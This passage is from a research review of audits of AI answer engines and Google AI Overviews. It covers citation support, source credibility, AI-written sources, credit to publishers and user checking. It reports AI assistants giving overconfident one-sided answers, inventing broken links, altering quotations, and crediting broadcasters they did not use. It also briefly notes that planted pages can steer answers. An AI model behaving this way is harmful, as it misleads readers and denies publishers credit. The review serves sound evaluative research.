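There are reasons to be cautious about the highest of these figures. An average Perplexity report had about 30 statements and six citations, and 58% of its citations were accurate, which is three or four per report. That is hard to reconcile with 97.5% of relevant statements lacking any support, unless nearly all the accurate citations accompanied statements that the model judge had classified as irrelevant. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also give Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. The judge's decisions about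 support had a correlation of 0.62 with human decisions on 100 test cases, which the researchers call moderate agreement.

An answer can have perfect citations and still leave out one side of a debate, so *DeepTRACE* includes two measures for the debate questions. An answer is one-sided if it has no statements in favor or no statements against. It is overconfident if it is one-sided and a model judge rates the confidence of its tone 5 out of 5. Perplexity's search mode was one-sided on more than 83% of debate questions and sounded very confident in over 90% of its answers. The deep research modes were one-sided on 55% to 95% of these questions but overconfident on fewer than 20%. Copilot was one-sided most often but gave no overconfident answers.

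Some of this one-sidedness comes from the questions. One asked why alternative energy effectively cannot replace fossil fuels, and an answer that lists only reasons it cannot does what the user requested. But an answer with even one contrary sentence was not labeled one-sided, so the answers that got the label were quite extreme.

### Three audits of AI Overviews

The best-known figures on AI Overviews come from tests that the New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to run. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short, known answers that OpenAI built to test models. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether each AI Overview answered correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the linked text supported the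 answer.

The accuracy of AI Overviews rose from 85% in the first round to 91% in the second. But the share of correct AI Overviews that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. In the second round, the linked pages supported 67% of individual claims, and 39% of AI Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked, but it judged support on every claim in the AI Overview. An overview could give the right year, link to a page that confirmed it, and still be counted in the 56% because of an unsupported sentence about something else. The 56% therefore doesn't show that most right answers had links that failed to confirm them.

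Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google had already made part of this case in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). They listed incorrect labels, topical bias and redundant questions among the benchmark's faults and released a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other.

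Errors in the answer key affect the 91% figure, because a true answer is marked wrong if the key is wrong. They hardly affect the support figures, because for those the judge compared the AI Overview with the linked text, not with the key. Google's objection that the test is unrealistic is stronger and applies to both. SimpleQA is hard trivia by design, and AI Overviews may well do better on ordinary questions. Oumi also sells tools for building models like its judge, so it stood to gain from a striking result.

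The Times extrapolated from Oumi's result to tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, a figure that *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) called difficult to pin down precisely. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour. A 9% error rate gives 51 million wrong answers an hour, but only if every search produces an AI Overview. Agarwal and Sen found that 42% of searches on desktop computers did, which would lower the figure to about 22 million. That estimate still assumes AI Overviews are wrong as often on everyday searches as on hard trivia.

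Xu and colleagues got a much better result from their trending searches. Their crawler opened each AI Overview in full and downloaded the pages it cited. The model Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning then split each overview into atomic claims and compared each claim with all the downloaded pages. It sorted the 98,020 claims from 7,491 AI Overviews into five groups.

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
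| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly. | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict. | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it. | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses it. | 7.0% |

The first two rows make up the 89% of claims that Xu and colleagues treat as supported. The cited text contradicted or conflicted on 4.1% of claims and did not contain another 7.0%. For example, one AI Overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but its source explained that the spacecraft would loop around without entering orbit. Contradictions like this are more serious than absent claims because the engine had cited a page with the correct information.

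Xu and colleagues also tested whether more credible sources lead to better-supported claims. They used a published index that rates the credibility of news sites from 0 to 1, with Reuters at 1.0 and Facebook at about 0.4. AI Overviews cited more credible sites than the ranked results did, but the correlation between source quality and claim support was only about 0.045, which is close to zero. This is plausible because support depends on whether the model represents a page faithfully, and it can misrepresent Reuters as easily as a tabloid. The index covered only about 60% of the citations and rates whole sites, not pages, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that better sources alone would fix unsupported claims.

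The most recent audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* by Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), has the worst result. The researchers searched Google in September 2026 for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection of realistic health conversations with physician-written grading criteria. They checked 12,175 cited statements with HallOumi, an earlier public model from Oumi, which found support for 47.1%. HallOumi had been stricter than human coders on a test sample, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI Overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

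### Why the rates differ so much

Health was the best-supported topic in Xu and colleagues' data, at 94.8%. Five months later, Agnoli and colleagues put support for health answers from the same product at 56.7%. Google may have changed the product in between, but the two groups also used different methods in nearly every respect.

| Audit | Questions | Judge | Text that could count as support | Share supported |
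|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1,450 mixed queries | People | Pages cited in the sentence | 51.5% of sentences |
| Stanford HAI | 1,200 medical questions | GPT-4 | Any source the answer gave | About 70% of statements (GPT-4 with search) |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 303 debate and expert questions | GPT-5 | Any source the answer listed | 2.5% to 87.5% of relevant statements |
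| Oumi | Factual trivia | HallOumi++ | The linked text fragments | 67% of claims |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | Any cited page except social media | 89.0% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health conversations | HallOumi, corrected | Pages cited for the statement | 56.7% of cited statements |

The fourth column probably matters a great deal. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the AI Overview cited, typically eight of them, so a claim could pass even if the link beside it did not support it. Oumi accepted only the passage a link pointed to, and could fail a claim that the next paragraph on the same page confirmed. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such choices can change the result. The study covered answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, including conversations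 donated by 613 users. The citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. Many of the remaining claims had support in another page the answer cited or in a search result it did not cite, which left roughly 15% to 20% of all claims, and sometimes more, with no support found in any of these pages.

Auditors also differ in how they treat statements without citations. Liu and colleagues' recall metric counts them as failures, while Agnoli and colleagues reported them separately. In Agnoli and colleagues' data, 20.8% of all statements were factual and had no citation. Adding those 4,996 statements to the cited ones and counting them as failures would lower the support rate from 56.7% to about 40%.

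Question difficulty can't explain most of the gap of nearly 40 points. HealthBench questions average 44 words, far longer than a typical trending search, and a page is less likely to answer all of a long question with several conditions. But Agnoli and colleagues found only slightly less support on complex questions than on simple ones, 46.3% compared with 52.2% before correction.

Pages that auditors can't read cause trouble in every study. Xu and colleagues skipped social media, which supplied 14.2% of the citations, so a claim taken from a YouTube video looked unsupported. If every failed claim in an AI Overview that cited social media was actually supported, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. The true figure is probably between the two. Pages also change. Only 48% of claims in the climate category were supported, mainly because these were weather searches and the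 forecast pages had changed before the crawler reached them. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues couldn't read about 15% of pages and left them out. Oumi kept only searches where it could find the exact passage behind every link, which avoids wrongly marking claims as unsupported but leaves a less typical set of answers.

The automated judges used to measure support can also make mistakes. In Agnoli and colleagues' check of 100 statements, human coders found support for 67% and HallOumi for 54%. Oumi checked its newer HallOumi++ by hand and found very few mistakes, but the sample it describes had only 25 AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues' judge matched human labels on 98 of 100 claims and overstated the support for the other two. However, the step that split the text into claims had missed about 17% of the facts, and nobody knows whether those facts had better or worse support than the rest.

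*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of research agents on biomedical questions, has the most direct comparison of judges. Two models examined the same 4,649 citations. GLM-5.1 marked 15.9% as pointing to a paper that did not support the claim, and Opus 4.7 marked 10.6%. GLM-5.1 was harsher than Opus on the other models' citations but more lenient on its own, of which there were only 97. By GLM-5.1's count, 37.4% of the papers fully supported the claim and 46.7% partly did, so the support rate was 37% counting only full support and 84% counting partial support as well.

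Xu and colleagues judged support generously. They gave the label "vague" to the Oscars answer that used an end time from the previous year's ceremony, so it counted in the supported 89%.

### From single claims to whole answers

A low failure rate per claim can still affect most answers. If 11% of claims are unsupported and failures are independent, the chance that all ten claims in an answer are supported is 0.89¹⁰, or about 31%. The other 69% of ten-claim answers would contain at least one unsupported claim.

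The average AI Overview in Xu and colleagues' data had about 13 claims. If unsupported claims occurred independently of one another, only 22% of answers that long would be fully supported. The actual share of fully supported AI Overviews was 41.9%. Some of the difference arises because short answers have fewer claims that could be unsupported, but it also suggests that unsupported claims cluster, with many answers having none and a smaller number having several. In 2.7% of AI Overviews, fewer than half the claims were supported, and in just under 1% none were.

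Because unsupported claims cluster in certain answers, more answers are entirely sound than a reader would expect from the 11% figure. But a reader who finds one unsupported claim has reason to distrust the rest of that answer.

The choice of unit also makes the same result sound better or worse. "Google's AI Overviews are 89% supported" and "58% of AI Overviews contain an unsupported claim" both describe Xu and colleagues' data.

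### How accuracy can rise while support falls

Oumi found that Gemini 3 was more accurate than its predecessor but that its answers were less often fully supported by the pages they cited. This could happen in at least three ways.

The newer model may have more facts stored from training. It can then answer correctly whatever the search returns, even if the cited page doesn't contain the answer. According to The Star, Google's own testing found that Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time without search, so stored facts alone do not seem to have been enough.

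Another possibility is that the answers got longer. Suppose the links support 80% of claims under both models. If answers went from two claims to four, the share with at least one unsupported claim would rise from 36% to 59%, close to the change Oumi measured. These numbers are only an illustration, and Oumi does not give the length of the AI Overviews.

Alternatively, the links may have become a poorer record of the text the model used. Oumi acknowledges that Gemini may use text outside the passages it links to, and pages it never shows the user. If Gemini 3 did this more often, Oumi would have recorded less support even if the answers were just as faithful to the text Gemini used.

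Agnoli and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between an AI Overview's support rate and its score for accuracy and completeness. AI Overviews with no sources scored about as well as those with them, earning 40.4% of the available points compared with 39.2%. But 89% of the points lost on accuracy were for omissions, which a citation can't make up for, so better support could have prevented false statements without changing the total score much.

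Amani and colleagues scored claims individually and found a link between citation support and accuracy. In ChatGPT's answers, claims that the nearest citation supported averaged 3.47 out of 5 for factual accuracy, while claims with no support anywhere averaged 2.84. An unsupported claim is therefore more likely to be wrong, even though the amount of support in a whole answer may be a poor guide to the quality of its advice.

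### The supporting page may not be the source

All six audits in the table compare finished text with the cited pages, so none can show that the model used a page when it wrote the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the model relied on the page. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

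A page can also contribute to an answer without being cited. In Amani and colleagues' data for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by search results that the answer did not cite. Some of those claims may have come from the model's memory and matched the search results by coincidence. Others probably came from the uncited page, in which case its publisher got no credit. The Tow Center, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC have examined this problem in news answers.

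Agnoli and colleagues suggest that adding citations after writing the answer might explain why support and accuracy were unrelated in their data. They could not distinguish this from two other explanations, that Gemini relied mostly on memory or that the web pages were out of date. Doing so would require comparing Gemini's health advice with and without retrieved pages.

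## Which sources do answer engines use, and do they credit them correctly?

Xu and colleagues report that only 41.4% of the domains cited in an average AI Overview also appear in the top ten results for the same query, and 29.8% appear nowhere on the first page.

The first page in this comparison has many more than ten links. Xu and colleagues counted 308,407 first-page links for 7,583 AI Overviews, or about 41 per page, including social media posts and some of Google's own help and account pages.

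Query fan-out could account for much of the mismatch. A page that doesn't rank for "how to fix a weedy lawn" may rank first for one of the searches the model generates from that question. Search Engine Journal reports that Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, has offered this explanation, but Google has not confirmed it. The sources from outside the first page don't seem to be worse. Only 3.4% of them came from social media and similar platforms, compared with 18.5% of the cited pages whose sites appeared on the first page.

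### Are the cited sites more credible?

Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite more credible sites than the ranked results do, with cited sites scoring an average of 0.732 out of 1 and first-page links 0.645. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Rise of AI Search*, after running 11,372 queries from up to 243 countries in 2024 and 2025. They found that AI Overviews linked to significantly more low-credibility sites than ordinary results did, and to fewer high-credibility ones.

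The two groups measured credibility differently. Xu and colleagues averaged a continuous score that combines several expert and crowd ratings. Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets as high, medium or low credibility. They combined medium and low as "low credibility", so an outlet with patchy sourcing counted the same as a conspiracy site.

These methods can give conflicting results for the same links. For example, if the ranked results contain one site scoring 1.0 and another scoring 0.1, while the AI Overview cites two sites scoring 0.65 each, the AI Overview has the higher average, 0.65 compared with 0.55. But if both of its sites are rated "medium", all of its sources are "low credibility" under the merged category, compared with half of the ranked results.

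A third result suggests that merging the medium and low ratings matters in practice. Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for, and looked up the sources in Media Bias/Fact Check. Sites rated medium or low supplied 11.4% of the sources in AI Overviews and 10.6% of those in ranked results. Nearly all of these sites were rated medium, and those rated low supplied only 0.5% and 0.2% of sources, respectively.

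| Study | Queries | Rating | AI Overview sources with a rating | Result for AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | US trending searches, spring 2026 | Score from 0 to 1 | 60.5% | More credible |
| Aral and colleagues | Mostly older real-user questions, up to 243 countries, 2024 and 2025 | High, or medium and low combined | 18.7% | Less credible |
| Grossman and colleagues | Questions about US politicians, late 2025 | High, medium or low | About half | Slightly less credible |

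Aral and colleagues' conclusion is based on fewer than one in five of the cited domains, because Media Bias/Fact Check rates news media and most of the web is not news. Their data set is also large enough that even a small difference would be statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues rated far more of their sources, but their comparison group makes the AI Overviews look better. Social media and similar platforms supplied 41.4% of the first-page links and 14.2% of the AI Overview citations. Facebook scores low on the index, so a page with many Facebook posts has a low average. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the gap. It is good that AI Overviews rely less on such posts, but that doesn't show that they cite better news or medical sources than the ranked list does.

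Xu and colleagues' result is more relevant for an American searching in 2026 because it is newer and covers more of the sources. Neither index was built for sites that answer ordinary questions about lawns or liver tests, such as those of university advice services and hospitals, so those questions remain largely untested.

### Which kinds of sites gain and lose

Grossman and colleagues' main comparison used 11,500 queries and added a third system, the Gemini 2.5 Flash chatbot with search turned on. The chatbot's sources had a Jaccard similarity of 0.16 with Google's ranked results and only 0.11 with AI Overviews' sources, even though both AI products use Gemini models. Someone who asks both the same question will therefore usually get answers drawn from different pages.

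Low overlap doesn't by itself mean that one set of sources is worse. Grossman and colleagues compared Google's and Bing's ranked results for 100 queries, using a measure of overlap that gives more weight to the top of each list, and the two scored 0.14. Google's ranked results and its AI Overviews overlapped more, scoring 0.23 across the full set of queries. People don't generally treat the larger difference between Google and Bing as a problem.

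Compared with ranked results, AI Overviews and Gemini were also less likely to cite government sites, educational institutions and popular sites in general, and more likely to cite sites that Google owns, above all YouTube. Citing fewer government pages matters most for questions that have an official answer. For the questions about politicians, AI Overviews cited congress.gov less often and news outlets such as the New York Times and AP more often. Gemini drew more on Fandom, a collection of fan-written encyclopedias, and on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI.

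The evidence on whether AI Overviews help small sites is mixed. In Grossman and colleagues' data, the 1,000 most popular sites supplied the first source for 52.7% of queries in ranked results and 40.0% in AI Overviews, but the gap shrank to 1.3 percentage points when all sources were counted. Aral and colleagues, who used a different popularity list and counted every position equally, found that AI Overviews linked to the top 1,000 sites significantly more often than ranked results did. Given these findings, publishers have little reason to expect AI Overviews to favor either small or large sites.

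Some sites are absent because their owners opted out. Publishers can block "Google-Extended" to keep their pages out of training for future Gemini models and out of the Gemini chatbot's search-based answers. Grossman and colleagues identified 21 popular publishers that Gemini never cited, including Reuters, the BBC and *Nature*. All of them had blocked Google-Extended, so Google appears to be honoring the request.

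Google says that blocking Google-Extended does not affect AI Overviews. But Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were significantly less likely to cite sites that block it, even after accounting for each site's popularity and subject. This doesn't prove that blocking caused the difference, because these sites might have something else in common that explains it.

### Pages written by AI

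A citation doesn't show whether a person or AI wrote the cited page. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers extracted text from 19,154 of them and ran it through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged about 16% of these pages as AI-written.

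Copilot had the highest rate, 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. ChatGPT's figure is probably too low because it is based on 765 flagged pages out of all 10,453 it cited, including pages whose text the researchers could not extract.

The 16% figure depends on the accuracy of the detector, Pangram, which can mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa. Allaham and Diakopoulos first tested Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, on 200 texts by people and 200 that they had generated with recent models. Neither program made a mistake. They then tested both on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. Pangram classified 33 of these, or 31.4%, as human. The two programs flagged almost the same number of articles but agreed on only 82% of them. AI may not have written all 105 articles, so the true miss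 rate could be lower.

If Pangram missed AI-written pages at that rate among the cited sources, the real share would be about 23%. Wrongly flagged human pages are probably a smaller problem. Pangram flagged none of 200 human texts, so its true error rate on human writing is likely below 1.5%, which would mean fewer than 300 of the 3,056 flagged pages were wrongly flagged. But those texts all dated from before 2022, so they don't include anything a person wrote and then polished with a chatbot. Some of the flagged pages were in PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers, where authors may well have used AI to correct their English.

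An AI-written page can be accurate. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the flagged pages contained more mistakes than the others, so their result is only about whether AI wrote the pages.

*Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI Overviews with queries on what Google calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, such as health and personal finance, where bad information can do serious harm. AI Overviews cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even among pages at the same search rank. The difference was largest near the top of the rankings and came mainly from citations to pages outside the retrieved results.

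This doesn't show that Google's system favors machine-written text as such. Sites that publish AI-written pages in bulk often aim each page at one common question and answer it in the first paragraph, which would suit a system that searches for relevant passages. Pages that people wrote in the same way might do equally well. Whatever the cause, summaries on the topics where mistakes do the most harm draw on more machine-written pages than search rank alone would predict.

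### When three sources are really one

AI-written pages make it harder to judge how strongly agreement between sources supports a claim. Suppose a garden blogger writes that grass seed can be sown six days after applying a certain herbicide, instead of the six weeks given on the label. Two other sites use a language model to rewrite the post, and an answer engine cites all three pages. The reader sees three sites that agree, but the claim on all three comes from one blogger's mistake.

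Three independent pages are much more reliable than one page and two copies of it. If each page had a 20% chance of being wrong and their mistakes were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. If two of them repeated the first, the chance would still be 20%.

Copying is much older than AI. Newspapers reprint stories from news agencies, but they usually keep the wording and the agency's name, so a careful reader can tell that ten reports come from one reporter. A language model can change every sentence and leave out the source, and all three garden pages would still pass a citation audit.

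The chain of sources can also include another AI product. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, one of the sites with the most flagged pages describes itself on its homepage as an "AI-powered research tool". When an answer engine cites a page like that, it is summarizing another system's summary, and the reader has to follow at least one more set of links to reach the original work.

### Planted pages

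A single unreliable page can change an answer even when the engine has retrieved better ones. In December 2025, hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner. The AI Overview named Paul and cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, claimed he had won.

That post was a joke and probably wasn't meant to influence Google, but other people are trying to do so. Allaham and Diakopoulos point to research on attacks that put false text where an engine will retrieve it, and to companies that publish AI-written "best" lists that rank their own products first.

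Spammers have tried to manipulate ranked results for as long as search engines have existed. But a generated answer can repeat a planted claim without naming the site or company behind it.

Answer engines also draw on a wide range of sites, which makes screening difficult. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's data, 59.1% of the cited domains appeared only once, and 97.1% of the pages flagged as AI-written came from outside the 25 most-cited domains. Removing a few notorious sites would therefore have little effect. The risk is probably greatest for questions that few reliable pages address, like the one about eating rocks, because a planted page has less competition. How often planting succeeds in everyday use is unknown.

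### The Tow Center's test of credit

Even if an engine finds a good source, it can credit the wrong one. Misattribution deprives the publisher of recognition and visits, and it leaves the reader unable to check the claim. In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested how well eight AI search tools could identify where a piece of text came from, and it published the results that March in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR).

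CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested whether AI search tools could identify the article an excerpt came from. The researchers took one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers. They gave every excerpt to every tool, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results.

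The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, while Grok 3 got 94% wrong. Except for Microsoft's Copilot, which declined more often than it answered, the tools rarely declined to answer or expressed doubt. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signaled uncertainty in only 15 answers, and never declined. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more answers right than the free ones but also more answers wrong, because they attempted more.

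Many links did not work. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 linked to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's answers had invented or broken links. A reader who clicks an invented link may assume the publisher has taken the article down.

Other links led to republished copies of articles. *USA Today* had blocked ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects web pages for it, but ChatGPT cited a version of a *USA Today* article on Yahoo News. The *Texas Tribune* had a partnership with Perplexity, but the paid version of Perplexity cited republished copies for three of the ten *Tribune* excerpts. Readers lose little if the copy's text is identical, but the organization that paid for the reporting loses both the credit and the visit.

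Licensing deals did not guarantee accurate credit. The *San Francisco Chronicle*'s owner had a content agreement with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the newspaper and gave no web address for it. *Time*, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers the tools identified most accurately.

The test has limits, most of which CJR acknowledges. People seldom paste in a paragraph and ask who published it, so "60% wrong" is not the error rate for ordinary news questions. Each tool saw each excerpt only once, and a second attempt might have given a different answer. A tool that was blocked from a publisher's site could not be expected to find the article, but it could have said so. The models are also now nearly two years old. Still, the test was designed so that conventional search could do the task almost perfectly, so the result is a fair criticism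 of products that companies were offering as replacements for search.

### The broadcasters' study

A larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, used questions that people really ask. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and published the results in October 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Some broadcasters added questions of their own. The study had 271 journalists rate about 3,000 answers, and its headline figures come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

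The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of these answers. Sourcing issues were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy issues at 20%. A significant sourcing issue could mean that the cited page did not support the claim, that the answer had no links, or that it credited information to an organization in a way nobody could verify.

Gemini accounts for much of the overall rate of significant sourcing issues. It had such issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%.

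The wording of the questions probably made Gemini look worse. Each one began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would include, and Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without using its work. When Canada's CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini listed causes "according to CBC News" and cited five pages, none of them from CBC. The journalists found such false or uncheckable credit in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. Gemini was no worse than the others on accuracy, with all four having accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

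Some of the misattributions went beyond a wrong link:

- Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on the Georgian broadcaster's website. It concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not.
- Gemini answered the same question for Radio France by presenting lines from a satirical radio segment as the broadcaster's reporting, with a link to a video from a British newspaper.
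- ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal, although the page it cited named the right speaker.
- Perplexity reworded a union leader's complaint about "savage pay cuts" and left the new version in quotation marks.

Of the 1,053 answers that included direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with those quotations. A false quotation is worse than a poor paraphrase because readers take quotation marks to mean that someone used those words.

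Some long lists of links included pages that the answer never referred to. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, but referred to only three of them. The other six included a 2012 article about mumps. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations". The assistants also sometimes chose sources that a news editor would reject. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a website that, according to Czech Radio, Czech military intelligence had identified as spreading Russian disinformation.

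Publishers can lose readers' trust because of errors that answer engines make. In BBC research released alongside the study, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

The broadcasters have an interest in these results because they want stricter rules on how AI companies use and credit their journalism, and their own staff rated the answers. The EBU reduced the risk of bias by hiding the assistants' names from the journalists and having project teams check every significant issue. Many broadcasters normally block AI crawlers but lifted the blocks during the test, which favored the assistants by giving them better access to the broadcasters' articles than usual. The study left out AI Overviews, which often did not appear for these questions, so its figures shouldn't be applied to Google's results page.

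The assistants showed some sign of progress since a similar BBC test six months earlier. On the BBC's questions alone, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Easier questions may explain part of the fall, because the second round had fewer fast-moving stories, which are harder for assistants. But the first round used paid versions of three of the four assistants, and the free versions in the second round still did better overall.

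The figures have not been fully updated since October 2025. The German broadcaster DW, which took part in the study, said in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 the EBU called for enforceable accountability for AI companies, and Advanced Television's report on the event, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still relied on the October 2025 results. The 45% and 31% figures describe the assistants as they were in mid-2025, and all four have changed models since then.

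More recent evidence suggests that the problem of credit has persisted beyond those models. In the 2026 study by Amani and colleagues, the citation directly after a claim supported it less than half the time, and many claims had support only in search results that the answer never cited. Working links and correct publisher names would not fix those cases, because the answer left out the page that deserved the credit.

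## Do users check what they are told?

People rarely open the sources that an AI Overview cites. The best-known evidence, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults in March 2025. On results pages with an AI Overview, they clicked a cited source in 1% of visits and an ordinary result in 8%. On pages without one, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of pages without one.

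Pew had a list of the web addresses each person visited but could not see their screens, so it counted a click whenever the next address on the list matched a link on the results page. It collected those pages in April, and some of the AI Overviews may not have appeared when people searched in March, which would make the measured click rate too low. But even if only half of them had appeared, the click rate for cited sources would have been about 2%.

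The gap between 8% and 15% is harder to interpret. AI Overviews appeared for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of searches with one or two. Many very short searches are for a particular website, which the person then clicks on, so part of the gap probably comes from differences between the searches rather than from AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen's field experiment is better evidence. It found that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by close to 40%.

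Clicks are also an imperfect measure of checking. Someone might open a cited page to read more, or might check an answer by running another search without clicking a citation. The 1% figure shows that people rarely use the links provided for checking, but the true rate of checking could be higher.

### What people look at

*An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) recorded where 36 people looked on ten results pages in a laboratory in Melbourne. For each page, participants read a short scenario, such as wanting to know how much the average American gives to charity, and then opened a copy of a Google results page with an AI Overview above ten ranked results. On average they looked at the AI Overview for 27 seconds and the ranked results for 15 seconds, although the ranked results contained nearly three times as many words.

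Participants scrolled past the AI Overview, but only briefly. All 36 looked at the first ranked result at least once during the ten tasks, and 25 looked as far down as the tenth result. About 44% of the average page was visible without scrolling, and participants spent four times as long looking at that part as at everything below it. The first ranked result received 9% of their looking time, compared with 31% in an earlier experiment by other researchers that used pages with only ranked results, though the pages and participants were different.

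How people divided their time also depended on the task. When they needed to find a single fact, they spent 33 seconds on the AI Overview and 14 on the ranked results. When they needed to understand a subject, they spent 26 and 19 seconds, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that people turn to the links when they need more than a quick answer, but the evidence is weak because the study had unequal numbers of each type of task.

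Eight participants mentioned a need to check AI summaries. One described using the ranked results "to help confirm or cross-check" the AI Overview, a check that a count of citation clicks would miss. Allawati and colleagues could not measure citation clicks because they had removed the links from the AI Overviews to suit the eye-tracking equipment. Four participants gave the lack of sources as a reason for distrust. Almost three-quarters of the group had a master's degree or a doctorate, so they may have been more inclined to cross-check than most people.

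### What people say they do

Surveys are much more reassuring. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked its output at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did.

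The 75% and 1% figures can both be right because Kelley and colleagues counted people who ever check, while Pew counted visits in which someone clicked a citation. If three-quarters of users each checked one answer in 20, they would check less than 4% of all answers. The Kelley survey also covered every use of generative AI, including work documents that a boss or client would see, and people may overstate a habit that sounds responsible.

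Studies that observed people using chatbots fall between the two. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that participants using ChatGPT hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time, with lower rates on the other systems. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, even on Qwen, a Chinese model whose references were less accurate. People who know that researchers are watching probably check more than they would at home.

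Some evidence points the other way. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) studied real browsing and found that people who start using chatbots then visit a wider range of websites and increasingly combine chatbots with ordinary search. Some of those extra visits may be checks, but someone planning a holiday with a chatbot would also visit many sites afterwards without verifying anything it wrote. The finding covers people who chose to use a chatbot, and may not apply to people who see an AI Overview during an ordinary search.

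### How citations affect trust

Even if people seldom open citations, the links may influence them just by being there. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested this with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. Participants read answers to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime. The answers came from Google's AI search feature, then still experimental, and their wording was the same for every group. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

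The table shows how each addition changed the scores, compared with a group that saw the AI answer without links or other extras.

| What the group saw | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| An explanation of how AI search works | No clear change | No clear change |
| Colors marking more and less certain statements | −0.16 | −0.18 |
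| The share of other users who found it helpful | No clear change | No clear change |
| The same text, presented as an ordinary search extract and not as AI | +0.04, possibly chance | +0.14 |

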